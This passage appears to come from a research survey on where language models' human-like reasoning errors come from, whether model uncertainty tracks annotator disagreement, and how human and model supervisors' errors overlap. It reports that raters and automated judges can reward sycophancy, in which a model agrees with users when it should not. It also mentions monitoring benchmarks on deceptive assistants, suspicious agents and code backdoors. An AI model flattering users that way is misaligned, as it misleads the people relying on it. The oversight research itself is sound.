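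Models can also learn beliefs that their training text doesn't state outright. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that three models trained on first-person reactions chose the underlying belief more often than models trained on neutral text, in every combination of belief and random seed. Removing false statements from training text might therefore not stop models from learning some of the beliefs behind those statements.

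Some errors come and go during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of OLMo 3, a model with public training data, saved at successive points in pretraining. On new versions of three puzzles like the bat and the ball, the 32-billion-parameter model switched repeatedly between the tempting wrong answer and the correct one. A smaller model mostly kept giving the tempting answer on two of the three.

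The most dramatic example came from an arithmetic test in which OLMo 3 was given a series of sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the pattern. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and returned to almost 82% within 40 billion tokens of a training run of trillions.

The developers had shuffled the text randomly, so the proportion of human mistakes in it should have stayed about the same. If models made each error as often as it appeared in their training text, their accuracy shouldn't have jumped like this. Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow and general ways of solving a problem compete for limited space in the model, and that the most recent text can determine which one the model uses. When they continued training on text selected to favor one or the other, the model settled into the intended behavior on the arithmetic test. They did not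 try this with the bat-and-ball puzzles.

### Pretraining or later training?

Raters' preferences and instruction tuning can explain an error only if later training creates or strengthens it. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested for this by comparing models before and after such training. The biases they measured included belief bias in syllogisms and the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes. For example, people often choose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average.

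| Bias score (1 = strongest human-like bias) | GPT-3, before → after | T5, before → after | Mistral 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

A pretrained model may score near zero because it can't do the task, so these scores alone don't show that later training created the biases. In a related test about choosing between products, the pretrained GPT-3 almost always picked the last option, whatever it was. When the researchers showed the pretrained Mistral model a few unrelated examples of the question format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. In that case, at least, the bias seems to have existed before the later training.

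The comparison by Lampinen and colleagues also gives little evidence that instruction tuning is the main cause, because content effects were not consistently stronger or weaker in their instruction-tuned models.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping instruction data between models. They finetuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own instruction data and on each other's, with three random seeds each, and measured 32 biases in every model. If the instruction data caused the biases, models with the same instruction data should have had similar scores.

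Models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same instruction data. The researchers used a clustering score that is near 0 when groups overlap heavily and 1 when they are completely separate. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Pretraining therefore seems to matter more, though a score of 0.104 still means the groups are only weakly separated.

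This doesn't show that the models copied people's biases during pretraining. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text. Their original tuned versions also had opposite biases on some tests, with certainty scores of −0.13 for OLMo and 0.17 for T5. Both had learned from large amounts of human writing, so training on such writing doesn't guarantee a human-like bias.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked OLMo-3-7B to make thousands of random choices, such as naming a popular butterfly, after each stage of training. After pretraining, the model favored the same answer even when the question was reworded on 9.8% of questions, compared with 12.6% by the end of later training. Preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. The study measured arbitrary preferences rather than reasoning errors, but if biases in reasoning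 behave similarly, pretraining would create most of the stable ones and later training would mainly add ones that depend on the wording.

### What raters reward

Raters' preferences are a more natural explanation for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user when it shouldn't. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most earlier evidence was observational and didn't separate the effect of raters' choices from that of the training method.

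In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used an automated grader to score how far each response in three datasets of human ratings agreed with the user. In one dataset, the response people preferred agreed with the user more than the alternative did in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

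When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, raters in the Chatbot Arena dataset, where members of the public compare models, favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. Raters in Community Alignment, which recruits from five countries, favored the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. Raters can therefore reward a shared error, but whether they do depends on who they are and what they are asked to judge.

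Automated judges can create the same pressure without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played down those values. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not that it is typical.

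Pretraining can also influence how a model learns raters' preferences. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers raters will prefer, then use its scores to train other models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differed in the values they favored even when trained on the same ratings. Training on more ratings reduced the difference. Part of the bias in a reward model's scores may therefore come from its pretraining rather than from the raters.

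If raters prefer invalid arguments with believable conclusions, that preference could strengthen belief bias in later training, but none of these rating studies tested whether they do.

### Why people may err for different reasons

The experiments on activations and training data were all done on models, so they can't show what causes the same errors in people. Some causes of model errors have no obvious human equivalent. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) traces some order effects to models' architecture, in which each word can draw only on the words before it. This can make models sensitive to order regardless of what their training text contains. It may also contribute to anchoring in models, but people's anchoring must have some other cause.

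People also differ from models in how they overcome a tempting answer. Lampinen and colleagues note that the brain processes that override habitual responses are generally thought to be mainly outside the language areas. The models they tested have no separate system for this. Even if people and models acquired belief bias in the same way, they might need different things to avoid it.

Studdiford and Lupyan are more willing to draw conclusions about people. They argue that people, like models, solve everyday problems largely by matching patterns. Their evidence is that people's errors are stable and depend on the same irrelevant details as models' errors. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence about people is only behavioral. In the stew question, for example, people may be guessing at Ali's purpose, while a model could give the same answer because "stew" and "stove" often appear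 together. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can also reason abstractly, and that someone who makes one of these errors can often notice it on reflection.

Lampinen and colleagues called for experiments that change a model's training to find out which features produce content effects. To test whether models copy belief bias from people or acquire it from shared regularities, researchers could remove people's invalid arguments from one copy of a training set and add many valid arguments with false conclusions to another. The first change should weaken the bias if copying is the main cause, and the second should weaken it if the regularities are. None of the training experiments described here made this comparison. The comparison would only show how a model can acquire the bias. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on people, which would require controlling everything they hear and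 read from birth.

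## Whether a model's uncertainty follows human disagreement

Counting errors requires a reference answer, but people disagree about the answers to many questions, such as whether a comment is hateful, which emotion a message expresses or which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. Developers who collect several people's answers to such a question usually keep only the most common one. They discard the human label distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each answer.

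A model can also produce a distribution over the possible answers, and the spread of that distribution measures the model's uncertainty. If models were unsure about the same items people disagree on, a developer could find doubtful labels without paying several people to check every item.

### Why annotators disagree

Suppose two annotators disagree about whether "take another tablet if the pain comes back" is safe advice. The advice doesn't say how long to wait, so they may have imagined different situations. They may also have different values. For example, one may think adults should be free to take small risks. Or one may have clicked the wrong button, or not known that the drug can damage the liver.

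These causes of disagreement need different remedies. Extra labels will outvote most careless mistakes, and an expert can supply missing knowledge, but neither will settle a difference in values. An ambiguous item needs clearer wording or instructions. The label distribution looks the same in every case, so a developer can't use it to choose a remedy.

Many studies of disagreement use natural language inference, a task in which annotators read a context and decide whether a statement is definitely true, definitely false or neither. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) groups the causes of disagreement on this task into uncertainty about what a sentence means, guidelines that don't settle some cases, and the annotators' behavior.

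Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such disagreement is just noise. They asked 50 people to rate each of about 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale. If people had the same answer in mind and differed only through carelessness, the ratings for each pair should have formed one cluster around that answer. About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second cluster. Allowing for extra clusters also tended to improve predictions of held-back ratings, so the clusters weren't an accident of who took part.

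A year later, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) published ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* To screen out careless annotators, they mixed in items with obvious answers and blocked anyone who missed too many. One item describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones and asks whether she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators had called this definitely true, but 93 of the 100 new ones judged it neither definitely true nor definitely false. In another item, the new annotators split exactly 50 to 50 over whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

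Small panels can also hide disagreement. If 60% of all possible annotators would choose one answer and 40% another, five annotators will be unanimous about 9% of the time. Several of the studies described below had only three to five labels per item, which limits how closely any model could match the disagreement they recorded.

Vague instructions also cause disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science projects, following the same written rules. When they decided whether a text was about an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.64 after they rewrote the rules with clearer definitions. Having written the new rules and seen the texts before probably helped, but most of the recent language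 models they tested also agreed with them more under the new rules.

People can disagree and still feel confident. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. On text items, average confidence was 5.39 when all five annotators agreed and still 4.67 when they split three to two.

### Predicting the majority, being calibrated and matching the distribution

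A model that predicts the majority label well may still provide no useful information about disagreement. Suppose that on each of 100 items, 60% of people choose the most common answer, 30% choose another and 10% choose a third. A model that always gives the most common answer with 100% confidence predicts the majority perfectly. If the most common answer is also the reference answer, the model seems perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Yet its confidence does not reflect the 40% of people who disagree with each of its answers.

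Suppose a model gives the three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, exactly matching the human label distribution. Its top answer is always the same as the majority's. Yet the model is badly calibrated by the usual measure, because it is only 60% confident in answers that always count as correct.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argued that this makes the usual measure misleading wherever people legitimately disagree. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

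ECE = sum over groups of (share of items in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the example, all 100 answers fall into one group, with an accuracy of 1 and an average confidence of 0.6, so the ECE is 0.40. The model could reduce this to zero only by overstating how much people agree.

Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on part of ChaosNLI. They scored the human label distributions as if a model had produced them, and these perfect predictions had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model they had trained for the task, had a seemingly better ECE of 0.14, although it matched the human majority on only 74% of the items.

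How well this argument holds depends on what people are labeling. If they disagree about whether a reply is pleasant to read, there may be no right answer beyond their opinions, so the distribution of their labels is a sensible target. But whether a dose of medicine is dangerous doesn't depend on how many annotators think so. If 40% of them pick the wrong answer because they don't know the drug, a model that matches the split will give that wrong answer a 40% probability. For items like these, a developer still needs the model's confidence to reflect whether its answer is correct.

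### Measuring the match

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If pᵢ is the share of annotators who choose answer i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result is 0 when everyone agrees, and it is highest when the answers are equally popular, at about 1.58 bits for three answers.

Total variation distance (TVD) compares two distributions answer by answer. If qᵢ is the model's probability for answer i, then

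TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

TVD runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. A TVD of 0.2 means that 20% of the labels would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

The two measures can rank the same models differently, as in this example with three possible answers:

| | Shares of the three answers | Entropy (bits) | TVD from people |
|---|---|---|---|
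| People | 60 / 30 / 10 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Overconfident model | 95 / 4 / 1 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Reversed model | 10 / 30 / 60 | 1.30 | 0.50 |

The overconfident model picks the most common human answer but greatly understates the disagreement. The reversed model favors the answer that people choose least, but it has exactly the human entropy because entropy ignores which answer gets which share. The overconfident model is better for a developer who wants labels, while the reversed model is better for someone who only wants to know which items are in dispute.

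When there are only two options, researchers often use the variance p(1 − p) instead of entropy. It is highest, at 0.25, when people split evenly. Researchers calculate it for people and for the model on each item, then correlate the two. Suppose that 50%, 80% and 100% of people call three pieces of advice unsafe, while a model's estimates are 50%, 20% and 0%. The variances are 0.25, 0.16 and 0 in both cases, so the correlation is 1, even though the model and the people favor opposite answers on the last two pieces of advice. The correlation would also be 1 if the model's variances were all half as large as the people's.

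A model can therefore improve a lot on one measure and only a little on another. Baan and colleagues adjusted RoBERTa with temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by the same factor. This cut the model's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average TVD from people fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced the number of items where the model matched people very poorly, but also the number where it matched them almost perfectly.

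### From BERT to reasoning models

Early language models captured little of the disagreement among people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested BERT, a 2018 model, on items where its top answer matched the majority's, and found that its probabilities still did not match the human distribution well. The probabilities seemed to depend more on the dataset than on the item. BERT spread its probability over several answers on nearly every item in one dataset, and usually put it all on one answer in another. Nie and colleagues found that the best models of 2020 were almost perfect on items where people strongly agreed and barely better than guessing where they didn't.

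*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, trained on problems with checkable answers, with conventional chat models built on the same base models. The conventional models either answered directly or wrote a chain of thought first. The comparison covers five model sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and five sets of labels: one on hate speech, three on emotions and one on which chatbot reply is more helpful. The main results come from asking each model what share of annotators would choose a given label.

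On 1,000 random items from each set, no kind of reasoning was clearly best at predicting which items people disagreed about. Ni and colleagues also ran a harder test on 200 items per set where the minority was a third to a half of the annotators. The averages below are over the five sets of labels and show how far the models' estimates were from the true shares.

| Average distance from the human share | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
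|---|---|---|
| Conventional models, direct answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Conventional models, chain of thought | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| Reasoning models | 0.246 | 0.264 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning training makes models worse at recognising strong disagreement. The reasoning models won only 18% of 50 matched comparisons on these items. But the averages suggest a narrower conclusion. Without examples, the reasoning models did slightly better than conventional models that answered directly. They were consistently worse only than conventional models that wrote a chain of thought, so reasoning itself is probably not the problem.

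To look for a cause, the researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its conventional counterpart gave different estimates. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the guidelines and treated all annotators as applying them the same way, while the conventional model accounted for differences in people's backgrounds. The researchers suspect that training on problems with a single right answer encourages the reasoning model's approach.

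None of the averages in the table is good. The true share on these items always lies between one third and two thirds, so a program that answered "50%" every time would never be off by more than 0.167. Models that had recognised these items as disputed should have been able to do as well as that program. The models in the table are also all well behind the best models of December 2026.

### Emotions, captions and photographs

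*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models with 8 billion parameters each labelled every comment 40 times, and the researchers treated each model's 40 answers for a comment as its distribution.

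The models followed people's labels best for emotions that people tend to express in characteristic words, such as gratitude and love. They did worst on emotions that depend on context, such as approval and realization. This pattern suggests that the models respond to words like "thanks" more reliably than to the situations that make readers disagree.

Riedler and colleagues tested whether people disagree less when they see a photo than when they read its caption. They took 225 photo captions, each paired with a statement that might or might not follow from it. The same five people judged each statement twice, first from the caption and later from the photo. The photo reduced disagreement on 63 items and increased it on 85. People who gave the same label both times sometimes gave a different reason for it, which a label distribution can't show.

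The researchers then gave both versions to 13 open models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. The models' average TVD from people was 0.19 to 0.34 with captions and 0.39 to 0.56 with photos. Most models were also more uncertain about the photos, but this extra uncertainty wasn't concentrated on the items people disagreed about. If anything, the link between model uncertainty and human disagreement was weaker for photos.

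| Labels | Source of model uncertainty | Correlation with human disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (Ni and colleagues) | Stated share of annotators | 0.36 to 0.37 |
| Emotions, two options (Ni and colleagues) | Stated share of annotators | 0.10 to 0.34 |
| More helpful chatbot reply (Ni and colleagues) | Stated share of annotators | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Emotions, 28 options (Inoshita and colleagues) | Repeated samples | 0.20 to 0.24 |
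| Statements about captions (Riedler and colleagues) | Token probabilities | 0.24 (median) |
| Statements about photos (Riedler and colleagues) | Token probabilities | 0.15 (median) |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Ni and colleagues correlated variances and the others correlated entropies. Their ranges also cover averages over model sizes, for prompts without examples. Still, all the correlations are positive and fairly weak, like the link between models' confidence and people's response times on logic problems. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Noise in small human panels explains some of the weakness, but probably not all. On the 28-option emotion labels, a version of RoBERTa trained on the same dataset reached 0.47. But the researchers seem to have sampled their comments from the whole dataset, so some of them may have been in RoBERTa's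 training data.

Of these, the labels on chatbot replies are most like what developers use in training, and the models were poor at predicting disagreement about them.

### When several models disagree

Nakamura and colleagues found a clearer link by measuring disagreement between models rather than one model's uncertainty. Their 13 models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and each decided whether a text belonged to a category. Two models picked at random would disagree about 8% of the time on texts where the three people agreed, and about 24% of the time on texts where the people were split.

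On these split texts, the models chose the same label as the two-person majority about 66% of the time. A randomly chosen member of the three-person panel would match the majority 67% of the time, so the models agreed with it about as often as a panel member did.

This result doesn't contradict the weak correlations, because disagreement can be three times as common on split texts even if many individual texts don't fit the pattern. A panel of different models may also be more informative than repeated answers from one, since models from different developers don't all misread a text the same way. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that models became less certain as annotators disagreed more, but that larger models were more confident and further from the human labels than smaller ones. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) similarly describes recent studies of models'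 label distributions as showing partial alignment that differs between models.

A panel of similar models can agree on many items that people disagree about. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image-recognition networks, which are not language models, with human labels for two sets of images. On 33.5% of the images of faces, all eight networks agreed on the expression but people did not. The same was true of 50.4% of the pictures of animals and vehicles.

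The 50.4% probably overstates the problem. About 51 people labelled each picture of an animal or vehicle, and one dissenting label was enough to count the people as divided. If each person had a 2% chance of a random slip, about 36% of pictures would get a unanimous label, almost exactly the share that did. Slips don't explain all the disagreement, since people often confused similar animals such as cats and dogs. The figure for faces is more convincing, because each face had at most ten labels.

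### Probabilities, samples and stated estimates

Researchers can measure a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to answers, how much its answers vary across repeated samples, or the estimates it states when prompted. Ni and colleagues compared stated estimates with repeated samples in 120 matched settings. On the random items, the stated estimates were closer to the human distribution in 92.5% of settings, and their variance correlated more strongly with human variance in 95%.

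But the model had a different task in each prompt. For the stated estimates, it had to predict what share of annotators would choose a label. For the samples, it had to name the most likely human label in each of ten samples. A model that does the second task well will name the majority label every time, so its samples should show little disagreement. The samples were also better at predicting the majority label. The comparison is good evidence that developers who want to predict disagreement should ask about it directly, but weak evidence that samples are a worse source of uncertainty in general.

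Samples also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, so changing it can change how models compare. In the study by Inoshita and colleagues, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased Qwen3-8B's correlation with human disagreement from 0.11 to 0.21, while GPT-5.4-mini's stayed at about 0.21.

In *CogBattery*, by contrast, a model's probabilities predicted whether it was right better than its stated confidence did. This is compatible with Ni and colleagues' findings, because a model's confidence in its own answer is different from its estimate of what other people would say. A model can assign high confidence to the label "hateful" and still predict that many annotators would disagree. None of these experiments compared all three sources on the same disputed items, so it is unclear which is best.

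### Training on label distributions

Most models learn from one label per item, which may explain why they fail to reproduce disagreement. Developers can instead train a model on the share of people who chose each answer, and this can help a lot, though not on every kind of item. Ni and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a language model far smaller than the others in their study, this way on thousands of items with several labels each. For hate speech, its variance correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best large model. For chatbot replies, it was only 0.02, lower than the large models scored without such training.

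In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) trained Mistral 7B to match the variety of people's answers in a task with many acceptable ones. About 40 people had guessed the next word at each point in a set of short texts. With training, the average total variation distance (TVD) between the model and people fell from 0.812 to 0.499. This is close to the distance between two halves of the human panel, 0.443, which is about as good a match as one could expect.

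Most of that improvement didn't require the full distribution of guesses. When Groot and colleagues trained the model only on the most common guess, the TVD still fell to 0.563, achieving about four fifths of the total reduction. Training on all the guesses also made Mistral worse at factual questions with one right answer. A model that learns to vary its answers where people do may also start to vary them on questions like these.

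It is also easy to overestimate the benefits of label distributions because collecting more labels often changes which answer is most common. A model may therefore improve because its labels are more accurate, not because they show disagreement. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated these effects using images of handwritten digits. They collected about six new labels per image, then trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels or the new distributions.

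On images that divided the annotators, networks trained on the distributions were 0.9 to 3.9 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the new majority labels, when scored against the original labels. The distributions gave less weight to answers that annotators had marked "unsure". Pavlovic and colleagues consider the better calibration on difficult images and the more consistent results across training runs more valuable than the gain in accuracy.

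They also tested whether a model's label distributions could replace people's. They used a second set of digits, generated to be ambiguous and labelled by an existing network. When people labelled these images, their most common answer differed from the network's on about a third of them. Networks trained on the machine-made labels learned them easily but didn't become uncertain about the images that people found difficult. A developer who uses a model's label distributions in place of missing human ones may therefore train a new model whose uncertainty doesn't match people's.

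In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained language models to state a confidence that matches how much people agree. The model gives a label, a reason that mentions why people might disagree, and a confidence score. Part of its reward is 1 minus the distance between its stated distribution and the human one. If 60% of annotators call a comment offensive and the model answers "offensive" with 95% confidence, the distance is 0.35 and this part of the reward is 0.65. If the model had stated 60% confidence, this part would be 1. They report that the method made models less overconfident on borderline items without making their labels less accurate.

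Adjusting a model's outputs after training takes fewer resources but seems to achieve less. Inoshita and colleagues tried three such corrections. The best one brought three of their models 12% to 14% closer to the human distributions but moved the fourth, Qwen3-8B, slightly further away.

### Using disagreement to find doubtful labels

Nakamura and colleagues recommend having several models label a sample of texts, then having people review the texts on which the models disagree. Reviewers who find the instructions unclear can revise them before labelling the rest. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a similar system that ranks items by the entropy of the models' votes, so that experts can focus on the most disputed ones. The system uses models from different developers because, in a preliminary test, agreement depended more on the underlying model than on the expert role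 assigned in the prompt.

The face images that Singh and Pakrashi studied show how such a filter might perform. The eight networks disagreed on 1,562 of the 3,572 images, and people were divided on 88% of these, so most of the flagged images were worth reviewing. But people were also divided on 59% of the images where the networks agreed, so the filter would have missed 1,195 disputed images, or 46% of all the disputed ones. A panel of more varied models might miss fewer.

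Collecting several human labels for every item would reveal these disputes directly, but it would cost more and would miss errors that nearly everyone makes. On Studdiford and Lupyan's question about the stew, for example, fewer than 1% of people gave the reference answer, "colder". The entropy of these answers is less than 0.1 bits, so by this measure the question was one of the least uncertain items in the study. A model trained to match the human distribution would learn to give the wrong answer with at least 99% confidence.

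If a model is confident in the same answer that people agree on, neither its uncertainty nor human disagreement will flag the item for review. The developer would need to check the answer another way, such as with a thermometer, or find a supervisor that makes different mistakes.

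## How different the errors of human and model supervisors are

Two studies from 2026 gave people and models the same items and tested how often each was right where the other was wrong. Many of the items called for judgements similar to those that developers use to train and check AI systems.

### The most a second supervisor can add

Suppose a person and a model judge the same 100 pieces of medical advice. Only the person is right on 10 of them, and only the model is right on 25. If we use the model's answers by default, switching to the person's would correct 10 mistakes and introduce 25. The opportunity Ω is therefore 10% and the risk R is 25%.

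A perfect chooser would use the right answer whenever either source gave it. Its accuracy is

model accuracy + Ω = human accuracy + R

In this example, it gets 25 more items right than the person and 10 more than the model, which is the more accurate of the two. In general, the gain over the more accurate source is the smaller of Ω and R. This gain is a ceiling because a real developer doesn't know in advance which answer is right, and the methods researchers have tried so far fall well short of it.

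### People and two models on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some are about whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, and others are about whether a chatbot's message is deceptive. In July and August 2026, 416 paid raters gave 35,613 judgements, about a third of them without the study's AI tools. Three unassisted raters answered each item, and the most common of their answers counted as the human answer. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, both well behind the best models of December 2026.

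The human committees were right on 62.5% of the items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk was 15.5%. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.375 × 0.347, or 13.0%, of the items. They were both wrong on 22.0%, so the excess joint error is 0.090, and

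φ = 0.090 ÷ √(0.375 × 0.625 × 0.347 × 0.653) ≈ 0.39

A perfect chooser between Sonnet's and the committees' answers would score 78.0%, 12.7 points better than Sonnet alone. The committees were right on 37% of the items that Sonnet missed. If their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, they would have been right on 62.5% of those items, and the gain would have been 0.625 × 0.347, or 21.7 points. The shared errors therefore remove about two fifths of the potential gain.

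Shi and colleagues report a slightly higher φ, 0.41, because they calculated it on only the 3,163 test items, which exclude the items set aside for tuning their methods. Recalculating φ from the published accuracies on the test items also gives 0.41. On the same items, φ between Sonnet and Gemini was 0.60.

People's errors therefore overlap with the models' errors, but less than the two models' errors overlap with each other, which makes people more useful than another model as a second supervisor. On the test items, the human committees and Gemini were almost equally accurate, at 64.6% and 64.9%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or the committees gave it would beat Sonnet alone by 12.1 points, while doing the same with Sonnet and Gemini would beat Sonnet by only 7.9. The committees also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

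The size of this difference is uncertain. Three people make more random slips than a model whose answer is the most common of five samples, and these slips lower φ without making people better at catching errors. But some raters may have consulted a chatbot, which would make people's errors look more like the models'. The instructions for the robot task prohibited outside help, but those for most of the other tasks didn't mention it, and nobody knows what the raters actually did.

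Mistakes in the reference answers could also raise φ, since the researchers accepted datasets with label accuracy as low as 90%. One questionable reference answer is that a robot should refuse to "slice the potato without guidance".

### When the model is far ahead

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found much less room for people to correct a model's errors. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with 420 paid, non-expert raters on items that included graduate-level science questions, long reading passages and transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants. On 952 test items, GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% and the raters' majority answer was right on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items.

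If that 8.9% also holds for the test items, R was 27.9% and both were wrong on 22.2%, which gives a φ of about 0.29. By this measure, GPT-5-mini's errors overlapped with people's less than Sonnet's did, but a perfect chooser would gain less because the raters were wrong too often to offer many corrections. The raters could also use the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so their answers may not have been fully independent of models.

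The effect of an accuracy gap follows from another formula for the opportunity:

Ω = human accuracy × model error rate − excess joint error

As a model improves, it makes fewer errors for people to correct. The table below varies the model's accuracy and keeps human accuracy at 62.5% and φ at 0.39, as in the comparison with Sonnet.

| Model accuracy | Ω | R | Ω if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
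| 65% | 12.9% | 15.4% | 21.9% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 19.9% | 15.6% |
| 85% | 2.6% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 28.1% | 6.3% |

When the model is right 90% of the time, people correct it on fewer than one item in a hundred, although the error correlation hasn't changed.

The opportunity that Shi and colleagues measured is therefore not typical of all supervision. They most often rejected a dataset because their screening model already did too well on it. The model scored 95.8% on one rejected test of finding backdoors (hidden malicious features) in code. Xu and colleagues left out a set of factual questions on which GPT-5-mini scored 98.3% and the raters 81.7%, because a perfect chooser could have gained at most 1.7 points over the model.

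The raters' expertise matters as much as the model's. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the raters got 44.3% of the graduate-level science questions right, and GPT-5-mini got 68.2%. Neither study tested specialists, who would probably do much better on these questions. That would narrow the gap and could increase the opportunity.

### Differences between tasks

The overall figures don't show the large differences between tasks. The next table uses the test items from Shi and colleagues. The values of Ω, R and φ come from the published accuracies of the people, Sonnet and the perfect chooser.

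| Task (dataset) | Humans right | Sonnet right | Ω | R | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies a user preferred (Attune) | 46% | 53% | 17% | 24% | 0.18 |
| Reasoning puzzles and humor (BBEH-Safety) | 40% | 49% | 11% | 21% | 0.37 |
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 71% | 73% | 11% | 13% | 0.42 |
| Factual questions (FACTS) | 80% | 81% | 10% | 11% | 0.33 |
| Whether a message is deceptive (Liar's Bench) | 47% | 47% | 15% | 15% | 0.41 |
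| When groups should be treated differently (Diff-Aware) | 38% | 84% | 7% | 53% | −0.06 |
| Whether a robot should carry out a task (SafeAgentBench) | 85% | 78% | 10% | 4% | 0.57 |
| Whether an AI agent is acting suspiciously (SHADE-Arena) | 61% | 69% | 16% | 24% | 0.13 |

A low φ doesn't guarantee a large gain. On Diff-Aware, which has only 58 test items, people and Sonnet erred almost independently, but a perfect chooser would gain only 7 points because people were rarely right. On the robot tasks, people were the better source, so a perfect chooser would gain only the 4% of items on which Sonnet alone was right.

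People and Sonnet both do badly on certain datasets, but this explains only a small part of the overall correlation between their errors. Calculating excess joint error separately for each dataset and then averaging over the items leaves about four fifths of it. Differences in difficulty between items in the same dataset could account for some of the remaining four fifths.

Guessing can also make the opportunity look larger than it is. If two people answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each would be right half the time, and each would be right on 25% of items where the other was wrong. Someone who always picked the correct answer when the two disagreed would score 75%. People and Sonnet both scored close to 50% on Attune and Liar's Bench, which each offer two options. These two datasets supply about a third of the total opportunity on the test items, and part of that is probably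 luck.

Another problem with Attune is that its reference answer is the reply preferred by the user in the original conversation, who had seen earlier messages that the raters and the models hadn't. In one case, both replies answered a question about music and hormones, and one ended by asking about a movie. The user preferred that reply, perhaps because the movie had come up before. A careful judge who hadn't seen the earlier messages could easily prefer the other one.

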